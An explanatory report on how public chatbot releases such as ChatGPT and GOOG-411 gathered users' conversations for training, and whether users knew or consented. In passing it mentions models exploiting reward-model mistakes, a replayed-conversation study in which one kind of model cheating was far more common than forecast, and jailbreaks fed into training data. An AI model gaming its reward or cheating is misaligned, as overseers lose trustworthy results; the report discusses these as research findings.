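# Public chatbot releases as a way to collect training data, and the consent of their users

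## How does a conversation with a chatbot become training data?

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Well-known chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use large language models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The companies that run chatbots record what people write to them and can use these records to train later models. Some companies released a chatbot to the public partly to collect such records. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared the privacy policies of six large American developers and found that all six appeared to train on their users' chats by default. In this report, a contributor is a person whose conversation or rating helps to train or test a model. An unwitting contributor is one who does not know about that use, whether or not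 a notice mentioned it.

### From web text to chatbot

Developers build a chatbot in stages, beginning with pretraining. They run the model over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it may follow a question with five more questions instead of an answer, because web pages contain lists of questions.

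The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For a chatbot, these are mostly dialogues that pair a message with a good reply for the model to imitate.

After that, most developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to the same message and mark which they prefer. The developer uses these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. The chatbot then answers many more messages, and the reward model scores these answers because there are too many for people to read. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

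*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied these stages to InstructGPT, a model it released some months before ChatGPT. The team started from the pretrained model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors as labellers. The fine-tuning set held about 13,000 prompts (the text a user gives the model), each with a reply written by a labeller. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of four answers gave the reward model six pairs to learn from, and a ranking of nine gave it 36. The difference between two answers' scores gives the predicted probability that a labeller would prefer the higher-scoring one, which is about 73% for a one-point lead. In the reinforcement stage, the reward model scored the model's answers to about 31,000 prompts. The team subtracted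 a penalty when the model strayed far from its fine-tuned version, because a model trained too heavily to raise its score starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models. A recurring notification there told them that OpenAI could use their data to train further models. Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 prompts from any one user, filtered out personally identifiable information, and excluded data from customers running products on OpenAI's programming interface. Customers supplied every prompt for the reinforcement stage and about four-fifths of those for the reward model, but only about one in nine for the written demonstrations. Labellers had to write the first instructions themselves because people rarely gave instructions to the original GPT-3. Labellers,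 not customers, also judged the answers, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that a labeller who sees only the prompt may misjudge what its writer wanted.

The first ChatGPT relied more heavily on paid work than InstructGPT had. According to OpenAI's launch announcement (2022), human trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. For the reward model, OpenAI took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, generated alternatives to some of its messages, and had trainers rank them. But ChatGPT's training still used customers' prompts, because OpenAI mixed the InstructGPT dataset into the new one. The general public became involved when OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" (a label for an early public release that its maker describes as a way to learn from users).

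### What one conversation can yield

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get her deposit back from her landlord. The chatbot replies with a page on tenancy law. She says she wanted a letter to send, and the chatbot writes one that threatens a lawsuit. She then asks for a short, polite letter that states the amount he owes. The next letter is polite but leaves out the amount. She clicks the thumbs-down button and closes the window.

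Her opening message is useful even without the rest of the conversation, because it is a realistic prompt. A developer can use it the way OpenAI used its customers' prompts in the reinforcement stage, which didn't require people to write replies.

A labeller who reads the whole conversation can see what the user wanted and write the answer the chatbot should have given at the start, which can then be used for fine-tuning. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such work at Meta, where annotators rewrote poor replies by the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A developer can also get the correction from the user. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019), a chatbot estimated how satisfied its partner was and, when the estimate fell too low, apologised and asked what it should have said instead.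 The partners' replies became new training examples, although the partners in that experiment were paid crowdworkers.

The corrected letter and the page on tenancy law form a comparison pair for training the reward model. A labeller can also make a pair by ranking two of the chatbot's own attempts.

The thumbs down is explicit feedback, a rating that the tenant gave on purpose. A developer can see from it that she was dissatisfied, but not whether the reason was the missing sum, the tone, or the three attempts it took to get that answer.

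Her objection, her rephrasing and her departure are implicit feedback: signs of satisfaction that a developer infers from behaviour. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used four categories of negative feedback: rephrasing a request, pointing out a mistake, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for clarification. They labelled 109 real conversations by hand and found that more than half of the users' messages in later turns contained feedback, though praise was rare. A silent departure is much harder to interpret, since another user might close the window because the letter was fine. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) has a model score users' reactions from 0 to 100 and instructs it to treat silence, sarcasm and thanks for the effort as no clear verdict.

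*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains a model without scoring its replies. The method shows the model the user's next message and computes how much more or less likely the model would now be to write each token of its earlier reply. Training then lowers the probability of the tokens that the user's message made less likely. The training data were 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to a chatbot in exchange for their logs. One small model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A still smaller model went from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on a set of hard technical prompts.

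Researchers disagree about how much such reactions are worth. Liu and colleagues trained models on answers that a stronger model had rewritten in response to users' complaints, which improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute such mixed results to the usual method of evaluation. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint in view. On real conversations, the larger model dealt with the complaint in 89% of cases with it in view and 70% without it; the smaller model did so in 53% and 26%. An automatic judge comparing two revisions often preferred the one that had missed the problem. However, a model also judged whether the complaints had been dealt with. On the real conversations, its judgments agreed only weakly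 with those of human annotators, and the standard favours revisions made with the complaint in view. The evidence is firmer for errors that the researchers planted themselves, where agreement was good and the larger model's rate still rose from 86.3% to 95.6% when it saw the complaint.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only about half of the complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. The tenant wanted a polite letter, but another tenant asking the same question may want the lawsuit.

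The developer can also use her conversation to test an unreleased model. It cuts the record off after her rephrased request, has the model write the next reply, and examines that reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports doing this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, to predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a release. Names and other identifiers had been removed automatically, though a writer may still be recognisable without them. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change correctly in 92% of comparable cases, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. Estimates of the actual rates were rougher, and one kind of cheating was 21 times as common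 as forecast.

### Why web text is not enough

Developers want chatbot conversations because they show what people actually ask for and where the developer's own model makes mistakes. They want them even though conversations are messy and often private, and the web already has plenty of text.

Ouyang and colleagues measured the difference that training on real requests makes. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and compared the resulting models with InstructGPT. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers nearly four times out of five. The public collections lean towards tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what customers did with the model. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison favoured InstructGPT because the test prompts came from the same sort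 of customers as its training prompts, but that similarity is useful to a company that wants to please those customers.

Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that for the coding assistant Cursor, a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. According to King and colleagues, developers admit that they have already scraped as much English text from the web as they can, which gives them another reason to turn to their own customers.

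### The data flywheel

People in the industry often describe a loop that they call the data flywheel. Use of a chatbot yields data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more use. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts the data part into an equation. If a firm's model handles a quantity of text *Q*, the firm's stock of useful data *D* changes at the rate

*ηQ − μD*

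where *η* is the efficiency with which the firm turns logs into training material and *μ* is the speed at which old data go stale as people's questions change. With steady use, the stock settles at *ηQ/μ*. If the feedback from data to use is strong enough, one firm ends up with the whole market; if it is weaker, several rivals survive. This is theory, and it assumes every link in the loop.

Chatbot use produces logs, but it is less clear how much of them developers turn into training data. A policy that permits training on chats does not show how much of it happens, and Kleine Buening and colleagues write that companies typically discard the information these interactions provide. In June 2023 the software developer Simon Willison wrote that outsiders could only guess what OpenAI did with its chats, and he treated the InstructGPT work as the best clue. In Meta's unusually detailed account,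 Nie and colleagues report that user signals were so noisy, even after heavy filtering, that they relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators. They kept two of the user signals they tried for selecting training examples: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and whether the user gave a thumbs up.

Some evidence suggests that the data improve the model. Meta compared each new version with the previous one on randomly chosen groups of users for a week, and seven of eight versions raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they did when they used them. One version lowered the second measure by 2.9%. But each version also drew on annotators' work and changes in method, so the tests cannot isolate what users' conversations contributed. Engagement is also a questionable measure of a better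 model. Cursor comes closer to isolating the effect, because it trains directly on users' reactions, with a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues report modest gains: the assistant's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

The last link in the loop, from a better model to more users, has the weakest evidence. Meta's tests show existing users coming back more over seven days, but they do not show anyone leaving a rival for a model with better data. One of the economists in PYMNTS's *Economists Challenge the ‘Data Equals Power’ Narrative* also says the loop breaks if a firm uses data mainly to extract value from its users, since that gives people no reason to come.

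### Training, testing, monitoring and personalisation

A company can use the tenant's conversation in several ways, which affect her differently. Training on it changes a model that other people will use. Testing a model on it leaves the model unchanged, though the results may lead the developer to change it. In abuse monitoring, software or staff check the conversation for breaches of the rules. Personalisation stores facts about her, such as the quarrel with her landlord, for use in her own later chats.

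Notices often don't distinguish between these uses. Amazon tells users of its chatbot, as King and colleagues quote it, that it may keep their interactions to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models". Williams and colleagues ran tests by replaying conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data for "model improvements", a phrase that also covers training. Conversations flagged during monitoring can also be used for training. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* ruled out training on chats unless the user agreed, but made an exception for conversations flagged for safety review, which could be used to train the safety team's models. A later version, in the copy kept by the tracking site ConductAtlas, allows flagged chats to be used for "model improvement" even after the user has objected.

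Most of these notices describe an opt-in or an opt-out arrangement. Under opt-in, the company uses a person's data only if they agree first, while under opt-out it uses the data unless they object. OpenAI uses both. According to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in, but individuals who use ChatGPT have to opt out. Opting out covers only new conversations, and if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Even if the tenant had opted out months earlier, her complaint about the last letter would have made the whole exchange available for training.

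## Which chatbots were released partly to collect conversations?

A privacy policy can show that a company may train on its users' chats, but not that it released the chatbot to collect them. The best evidence of that purpose is a statement by the company. Employees sometimes describe its motives to reporters, which is useful but harder to check. Outsiders also infer motives from what a company stands to gain, but this is weak evidence because almost any popular service produces data that its owner can use. One of the plainest admissions concerns a telephone line that Google ran years before ChatGPT.

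### GOOG-411

GOOG-411 was a free, automated directory service for the United States, launched in 2007. Callers dialled 1-800-GOOG-411 and said a city and state, then the name or type of a business. Speech recognition software turned their words into a search of Google Maps, and a synthetic voice read out the results. Callers could then ask to be connected to one of the businesses.

Google's blog post *1-800-GOOG-411* (May 2007) presented GOOG-411 as a way to reach people without an internet connection. *It's the Data, Indeed* (Battelle, 2007) quotes the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, who had speculated in April that Google designed the service to harvest voices, so that it could build its own speech database instead of licensing one. He reasoned that speech recognition had improved greatly once companies used it for directory assistance, which exposed it to millions of voices and accents.

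Marissa Mayer, a Google vice president, confirmed much of this in an interview that October. She doubted that free directory assistance would make money. Google Operating System's *Google Is All About Large Amounts of Data* (2007) quotes her as saying that "the reason we really did it" was that Google needed to build a good speech-to-text model, which it could also use for tasks such as searching the speech in videos. Google's experts had told her that building the model required many people saying many different things.

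Mike Cohen, who built Google's speech group, ranked the motives differently from Mayer. In Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011), he said the main reason was to offer local search by phone, although the company logged every call and found the recordings valuable for training. In a *New Scientist* interview excerpted in pbokelly's *Google's research chief* (2011), Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, also called capturing different voices and accents "one of the reasons" for a phone service. That article identifies the service as Google Voice, a later product, so he may not have been talking about GOOG-411. Mayer's and Cohen's accounts each show that Google wanted the data.

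GOOG-411's engineers planned from the start to collect data from its calls. *Deploying Goog411* (Beaufays, 2008) lists access to all the data among the advantages of hosting the service. According to *Deploying GOOG-411*, by Bacchiani, Beaufays and colleagues, the team saved and transcribed calls, tested the system on the most recent ones and retrained it on the rest. They decided against using human operators as a backup, partly because operators would have changed how callers behaved. The training set grew to thousands of hours of speech. Over seven months, the share of business requests that the system correctly accepted rose by about 25 percentage points, with false acceptances held at 10%.

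More recordings were only part of the reason. When the team trained the acoustic model (the part that matches sounds to speech) on 64 times as much data and changed nothing else, correct acceptances rose by 8 points. Typed searches from Google Maps were better than transcribed calls for predicting which words a caller would use. But Google already had those searches and could not use them to train the acoustic model.

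The callers' recordings soon helped Google build another product besides the directory. When Google added voice search to its iPhone app in November 2008, Cohen told MIT Technology Review (2008) that GOOG-411 had supplied most of the acoustic training data. Google closed GOOG-411 in November 2010, after newer voice products, which also collected speech, had largely replaced it. The maker of the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda later similarly reused private messages that people had submitted to another of its apps.

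### What OpenAI said about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses", according to its launch post. The company asked people to use the interface to report bad answers and mistakes by the filter that blocked unsafe content. It was most interested in harmful answers that could come up in ordinary use, rather than ones users had deliberately provoked. It also said it would apply the lessons to more capable systems.

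This is strong evidence that OpenAI wanted to learn from the public, but "feedback" is narrower than "conversations". People who report a bad answer know that they are helping the company, but people who only ask for a recipe may not. OpenAI did not mention training on ordinary chats in the launch post, although it did tell users in a notice inside ChatGPT that its trainers might review their conversations.

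The company also held a competition for the most useful reports. Under the rules of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), up to twenty people could each win $500 in credits for using its models through its programming interface. The credits had no cash value. Entries were open until the end of December, and three OpenAI employees would judge them on three equally weighted criteria:

- whether the report improved OpenAI's understanding of harms that could occur in ordinary use;
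- whether it was new, or helped OpenAI understand the system better;
- whether it suggested new ways to gather feedback from a wider range of people.

Entrants gave OpenAI a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use their submissions for its business purposes. The contest could have cost the company at most $10,000 in credits for its own service. It shows that OpenAI wanted careful reports about failures and would pay a little for them, but it provides little evidence about the bulk collection of chats, which didn't require a prize.

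*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) draws on interviews with four people who had worked on the chatbot. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that OpenAI had seen it internally as a research preview. Heaven describes collecting public feedback to fix its flaws as the more important part of that plan. After the launch, the team went through the worst examples that users had found. Agarwal said that they added the jailbreaks they found (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) to the training and testing data. She went on, "All of the data that we're seeing feeds into a future model."

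Read literally, that sentence covers every conversation, but in context she may have meant only the failures the team was studying. Either way, it shows that users' prompts were being used for training within about three months of the launch, and that someone who worked on the release described this as normal practice.

According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI began updating the chatbot within weeks in response to user complaints, including that its answers were too long. The company had already listed wordiness as a known flaw in the launch post, so the complaints mainly showed how much the problem mattered.

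### Rivals, timing and low expectations

OpenAI had commercial reasons to release a chatbot as well. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reprints a February 2023 *New York Times* column in which Kevin Roose reported some of these reasons. OpenAI had spent the year preparing GPT-4, a much stronger model, and planned to release it in early 2023 along with some chatbots. In mid-November 2022, executives told staff to release a chatbot built on the older model within two weeks. According to Roose's unnamed sources, some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first, and they also thought that feedback on the old model would help them improve the new one.

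Those motives are compatible, since fear of a rival explains why OpenAI hurried, and the wish for feedback helps explain why executives thought an outdated model was worth releasing. But Roose's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI declined to comment.

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that OpenAI executives had presented ChatGPT's release internally as a way to gather data on how people use AI, which would inform GPT-4. Their article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023). Hao also reports that OpenAI chose the release date because of a rumour that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, had a chatbot coming.

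Rivals matter less in other accounts. Staff told *The Verge* that some colleagues had wanted to wait for GPT-4 or a more polished product, but that OpenAI cofounder John Schulman cast the deciding vote for an early release. He and the chief executive, Sam Altman, thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly. *Forbes*, quoted in Willison (2025), reported that Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on tools for particular fields, and returned to it when those tools failed to catch on inside the company.

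I would not expect these accounts to agree on a single motive, since different people wanted different things from the release.

The accounts agree that almost nobody expected a large audience. The Verge describes an internal poll in which most employees guessed between 10,000 and 50,000 users. The highest guess in a betting pool on the first week was 100,000, according to the passage from *The Atlantic* that Willison (2023) reproduces, and Hao reports that OpenAI planned capacity for the same number. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. Nick Turley, who led the product, told The Verge that he had meant to release it, take the holiday, and then come back "to look at the learnings".

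OpenAI probably did not release ChatGPT to collect conversations from millions of people, but the smaller amount of data it expected could still have been useful for training. If 10,000 people had each sent four messages, OpenAI would have had more prompts than it used in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, and they would have come from members of the public instead of the developers and enthusiasts who used its Playground.

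ChatGPT's purpose also changed after its launch. In February 2023, when it had more than 30 million users, OpenAI announced a $20 monthly subscription. Agarwal told Heaven that "ChatGPT is a product now". From then on, OpenAI had a business reason to run the chatbot and would have kept receiving conversations whether or not anyone still thought of it as research.

### The argument for iterative deployment

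OpenAI justifies releasing models early as part of what it calls iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) describes this as releasing a system, learning from how people use it, and refining the safety measures in response. If this argument is right, collecting data from the public is part of making AI safe, and a company that kept its models in the laboratory would be acting less responsibly.

A team can only test for problems it has thought of, and a few hundred employees will not think of everything that millions of people will try. OpenAI made this argument before it released ChatGPT, after about two years of giving developers access to its models. It reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most, and that real use had exposed weaknesses in existing tests.

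If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, the failures of today's model are a warning about the next one's, and it is better to discover them while they do less damage. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the way to make the next system safe "is to learn from the current system". Gradual releases also give society time to adapt.

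This reasoning fit ChatGPT well. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, pointed out to Heaven that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. OpenAI had also tested the chatbot with trusted users and had staff and outside groups try to break it. It therefore had some reason to think that a public release would add little new danger while revealing a lot about how ordinary people would use the system.

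After the release, Leike and Agarwal both said that jailbreaks had not surprised them, but Schulman admitted that he had underestimated how much people would probe the chatbot's politics, and said that better choices of training data might have reduced the problem. Laboratory tests can easily miss this kind of thing. Later evidence of what a release can reveal is stronger, because Williams and colleagues could not have run their replay tests without records of what people had really said to ChatGPT.

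Several gaps remain between the argument and what OpenAI did. One is that the argument supports observing real use, which need not be public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing tests had missed in a model designed for long tasks. Staff found them during limited internal use, paused access and built new tests. The episode supports iterative deployment, as OpenAI says, but it also shows that a company can learn some of these lessons without involving the public.

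The argument also doesn't settle what a company may do with the records. A user could reasonably agree to have conversations studied for signs of danger but not used to train a more popular product. And a company can learn from harmful answers in ordinary use only after someone has received them.

The assumption of gradual progress matters most because safeguards built from an old model's failures may not work on a new model that can do something its predecessors could not. OpenAI accepts a version of this point in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, where it wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, in which case it would significantly change its plans.

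OpenAI treated its 2019 decision to withhold the language model GPT-2 as a product of an older and overcautious way of thinking in *How we think about safety and alignment*. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but said it rewrote the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way", as Fortune reported. His criticism matters because a company that sees its past caution as a mistake will find it easier to justify the next early release.

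### Unnamed models, comparison sites and free subscriptions

Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, before ChatGPT, as a research chatbot whose users could agree to share their conversations. Since ChatGPT, companies have found other ways to offer models to people who may supply useful data, and some are more open about it than OpenAI was when it launched ChatGPT.

Developers sometimes offer an unreleased model for free under a code name. In April 2025, OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, listed one called Quasar Alpha without naming its maker. According to the listing, the model was there to gather feedback, and both OpenRouter and the maker would log all prompts and replies. The model later turned out to be an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. OpenAI may also have trained on the logs, but this is an inference that the terms don't confirm.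 Users couldn't check the maker's privacy policy because they didn't know which company it was.

The declared purpose of LMArena, which began in 2023 as a research project called Chatbot Arena, is to collect data on people's preferences. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank models, and its terms allow it to share conversations with developers and to publish some of them. Critics infer that large developers use the site to tune their models, since they can test unreleased versions there and receive many of the prompts. Access to this data makes tuning possible, but does not show how much of the data developers train on.

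The evidence is weakest for the free subscriptions offered in India. In July 2025, the AI search company Perplexity made its paid plan free for a year to customers of the telecoms company Airtel. Google followed with an offer through Airtel's rival Jio, and in November OpenAI began giving new users in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper paid plan. The companies said the offers would widen access. Analysts thought the companies were trying to win customers who would pay later, and some said they also wanted data from a huge population that speaks many languages.

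The second inference is plausible, but the first motive would be enough to explain the offers. ChatGPT Go is still an individual plan, so OpenAI can train on subscribers' conversations unless they opt out. More subscribers therefore mean more potential training data, whatever the reason for the offers.

| Release | Date | Stated purpose | Evidence that the maker wanted data | Other motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
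| GOOG-411 | 2007 | Local search for people without internet access | Strong: Mayer called speech data the real reason, and Bacchiani and colleagues describe retraining on calls | Local search by phone, which Cohen called the main reason |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Getting feedback and learning about strengths and weaknesses | Strong for feedback, from the launch post and named staff; insiders add that it was meant to improve GPT-4 | Fear of rivals; getting AI into people's hands quickly |
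| LMArena | From 2023 | Comparing models by public vote | Strong for votes and prompts, which the site exists to collect; developers' use of them in training is partly inferred | Publicity for models that rank well |
| Quasar Alpha on OpenRouter | April 2025 | Gathering feedback | Strong for feedback and logging; training is inferred | Testing and publicity before a launch |
| Free subscriptions in India | From July 2025 | Wider access | Weak: analysts' inference, though OpenAI's terms permit training by default | Winning future paying customers |

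## What were users told, and did they understand it?

A person may contribute training data unwittingly because the company never told her that it trains on conversations, because it told her in a document she didn't open, or because she misunderstood the notice. Each problem needs a different remedy, since better wording in a privacy policy doesn't help people who never see it. ChatGPT's first notice left out most of what a contributor would want to know. Companies now disclose far more, but most users in two British surveys did not know that they could refuse.

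### ChatGPT's first notice

OpenAI showed early ChatGPT users three short introductory screens. The best surviving record is *Appendix 2*, a journal article supplement with images of all three. An undated transcription on the note-sharing site Scrapbox, titled *ChatGPT*, has the same wording.

On the opening screen, OpenAI called ChatGPT a "free research preview" and said it wanted outside feedback to improve its systems and make them safer. It warned that answers might be wrong or offensive and that the system was not meant to give advice. The next screen had only two sentences under the heading "How we collect data." One was "Conversations may be reviewed by our AI trainers to improve our systems." In the other, OpenAI asked users not to share sensitive information. On the last screen, it invited people to report which answers were good or unhelpful and to leave feedback on its server on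 Discord, a chat platform.

Anyone who read this notice had fair warning that a stranger might see the conversation and that OpenAI hoped to use it. The notice was much vaguer about training. "Improve our systems" could mean adjusting a filter or training a later model, and a newcomer had little reason to think of the second. The word "reviewed" also suggests that a conversation is used only if someone reads it, but a developer can train on prompts that nobody has read.

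The screens gave no retention period and did not mention later models. They offered no way to refuse except not using ChatGPT. OpenAI asked people not to share sensitive information but didn't explain what might happen to any they shared.

OpenAI was more open about training elsewhere. In January 2023, Penn read out a passage from what he called ChatGPT's terms of service (*You Ask, I Answer*, 2023). The passage included the question "Will you use my conversations for training?" and the answer "Yes", followed by the sentence about AI trainers. So within two months of the launch, OpenAI had disclosed in writing that it trained on chats, but users had to look for the disclosure. Someone who saw only the three screens could easily have contributed training data without knowing it.

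### The training switch of April 2023

OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a setting that kept their new conversations out of training in April 2023, a few weeks after Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The setting also turned off the user's chat history. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that while history was off, "new conversations won't be used to train and improve our models". People who wanted to return to their old chats therefore had a reason to leave training on, even if they objected to it.

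*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) reports interviews conducted that year with 19 users. Fourteen did not know about ChatGPT's existing privacy controls. The researchers also found several dark patterns in the opt-out, which are design choices that steer people away from an option. There were two ways to opt out, and the inconvenience discouraged people from using either. One participant said that if the option was hard to find, "I feel like the form will be complicated". Six participants expected to be able to exempt a single conversation, as with a browser's private mode.

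OpenAI's privacy policy was not much help to users who wanted to know more. The June 2023 version referred them to a separate help page for how OpenAI used information for training and what choices they had.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

King and colleagues report that in August 2025 Anthropic announced it would train on consumers' chats unless they opted out, rather than only if they opted in. It now keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if the user refuses.

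A footnote in King and colleagues' paper gets this change backwards, describing it as a move from opt-out to opt-in, although the main text has it right. If specialists can mix up the two terms, a customer reading quickly may well do the same.

Because of the change, even someone who had read Anthropic's terms carefully in 2024 and remembered them would have been wrong about the policy by the end of 2025. People who use several chatbots have to keep track of several sets of rules, any of which may change.

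### Six developers' policies compared

King and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of these rules. They chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and by some estimates together have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. For each company, they started with the main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025 and followed its links to anything that covered the chatbot. They also opened an account with each chatbot and collected the documents they found during sign-up and in the settings. In total, they collected 28 documents.

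They then marked each passage of the documents by hand, using a list of practices such as how long a company keeps data. They based the list mainly on the California Consumer Privacy Act, the strongest general privacy law in any American state, and added categories for AI training that the law doesn't have. A second team member checked each person's work. The table shows the main differences they found, plus Anthropic's later change.

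| Developer | Way to refuse training | How long it keeps chats | Uploaded files | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None stated | Indefinitely | May train on them | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Yes | 30 days if the user refuses training, otherwise five years | Not stated | Does not allow them |
| Google | Unclear | 18 months by default; three years for chats that reviewers have seen | May train on them | Trains on chats of those aged 13 to 18 only if they opt in |
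| Meta | No clear route | As long as it considers necessary | May train on them | Allows them from 13 and states no exclusion from training |
| Microsoft | Yes | For a limited time | Excludes their contents | Does not train on chats of signed-in users under 18 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Indefinitely | May train on them | Allows them from 13 and states no exclusion from training |

The retention periods have exceptions, because all six companies appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations and quality checks. Two entries are marked "unclear" because King and colleagues' text and tables disagree. In the text, Google gives no clear way to opt out and Amazon accepts users from the age of 13, while the tables show the opposite on both points. The researchers may have made a mistake, or the policies may be vague enough to support both readings. Their conclusion that Amazon,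 Meta and OpenAI probably train on teenagers' chats is an inference, based on these companies accepting teenagers without mentioning any different treatment of their data.

Amazon gives the least notice. Its privacy policy doesn't mention AI training, and King and colleagues counted it among the companies that train by default only because of a notice inside the chatbot.

For the other five companies, the problem is where the information appears. California's rules require a privacy policy to describe comprehensively what a business does with people's information. In nearly every case, King and colleagues found that the main policy left out practices described in a secondary document, though each company could have explained what it did with chats in a paragraph. To work out what OpenAI did, they had to read six documents: the policy, an addendum on data processing and four FAQ pages.

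### OpenAI's settings in late 2026

OpenAI's pages have become much plainer since the first notice. According to its *Data controls FAQ*, training is on by default for personal workspaces on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. Users can turn it off with a switch called "Improve the model for everyone", and they no longer lose their chat history when they do. For signed-in users, the choice applies to the whole account, so they don't have to repeat it on each device.

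OpenAI now also offers temporary chats, which are close to the private mode that the people interviewed in 2023 expected. These chats stay out of the user's history, and the company does not use them to improve its models "while they remain temporary".

People who use ChatGPT without an account can lose their choice about training more easily. The browser stores the choice, so anyone who clears its data or switches to another browser has to check the setting again. OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page* says that whether training is on by default depends on the user's location and settings, but it does not list the default for each location. Another copy of the same page says more bluntly, "Yes, by default we will use chats to train our models."

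Companies can answer complaints about consent by saying that the notices are public, the wording is clear, and refusing takes one switch. These pages support that reply, which is much stronger than it would have been in December 2022. It is a good answer to the accusation that OpenAI hides its use of chats, and a person who already wants to refuse should have little trouble.

It is less convincing for people who don't suspect there is anything to refuse. The switch's name doesn't mention conversations or training, and it makes turning the setting off sound like declining to help other people. A user looking through the menu could leave it on without realising what it controls. Surveys can partly show how many people are in this position.

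### How many people know

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) has the largest sample. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and surveyed 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Nearly all of these used ChatGPT. Of the 906, 53.8% did not know that a company could use their data to improve its model, 10.5% didn't believe that it did so, and 35.8% knew. When asked whether users could opt out, 76.5% were not sure and 14.1% knew that they could.

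Malki and colleagues found much higher awareness of training. They surveyed 211 people in Britain who used a chatbot at least monthly, and 75.8% had already heard that companies train models on users' chat histories. The difference may come partly from the questions. Grosse and Ebert asked people about their own data, while Malki and colleagues described a scenario about "a user" and asked whether participants had heard of it before. Recognising a practice when someone describes it is easier than having realised that it applies to you. Malki and colleagues had also defined model training at the start of the survey, because some people in their pilot study were unfamiliar with the idea.

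The two surveys are closer on the opt-out, which 28.9% of Malki and colleagues' participants knew about. In both, a large majority did not know they could opt out, even though OpenAI had offered the option since the year before Grosse and Ebert's survey. I would put more weight on this result than on either survey's figure for awareness of training.

Human review was less familiar than training. Only 39.8% of Malki and colleagues' participants had heard of a company's staff reading users' chats, although 91% thought it possible after reading the scenario. Human review was the one practice that OpenAI had stated clearly on ChatGPT's first screens. Most users can therefore be unfamiliar with a practice that was disclosed from the beginning. Participants had not necessarily forgotten the notice, since some may have joined later or used other chatbots.

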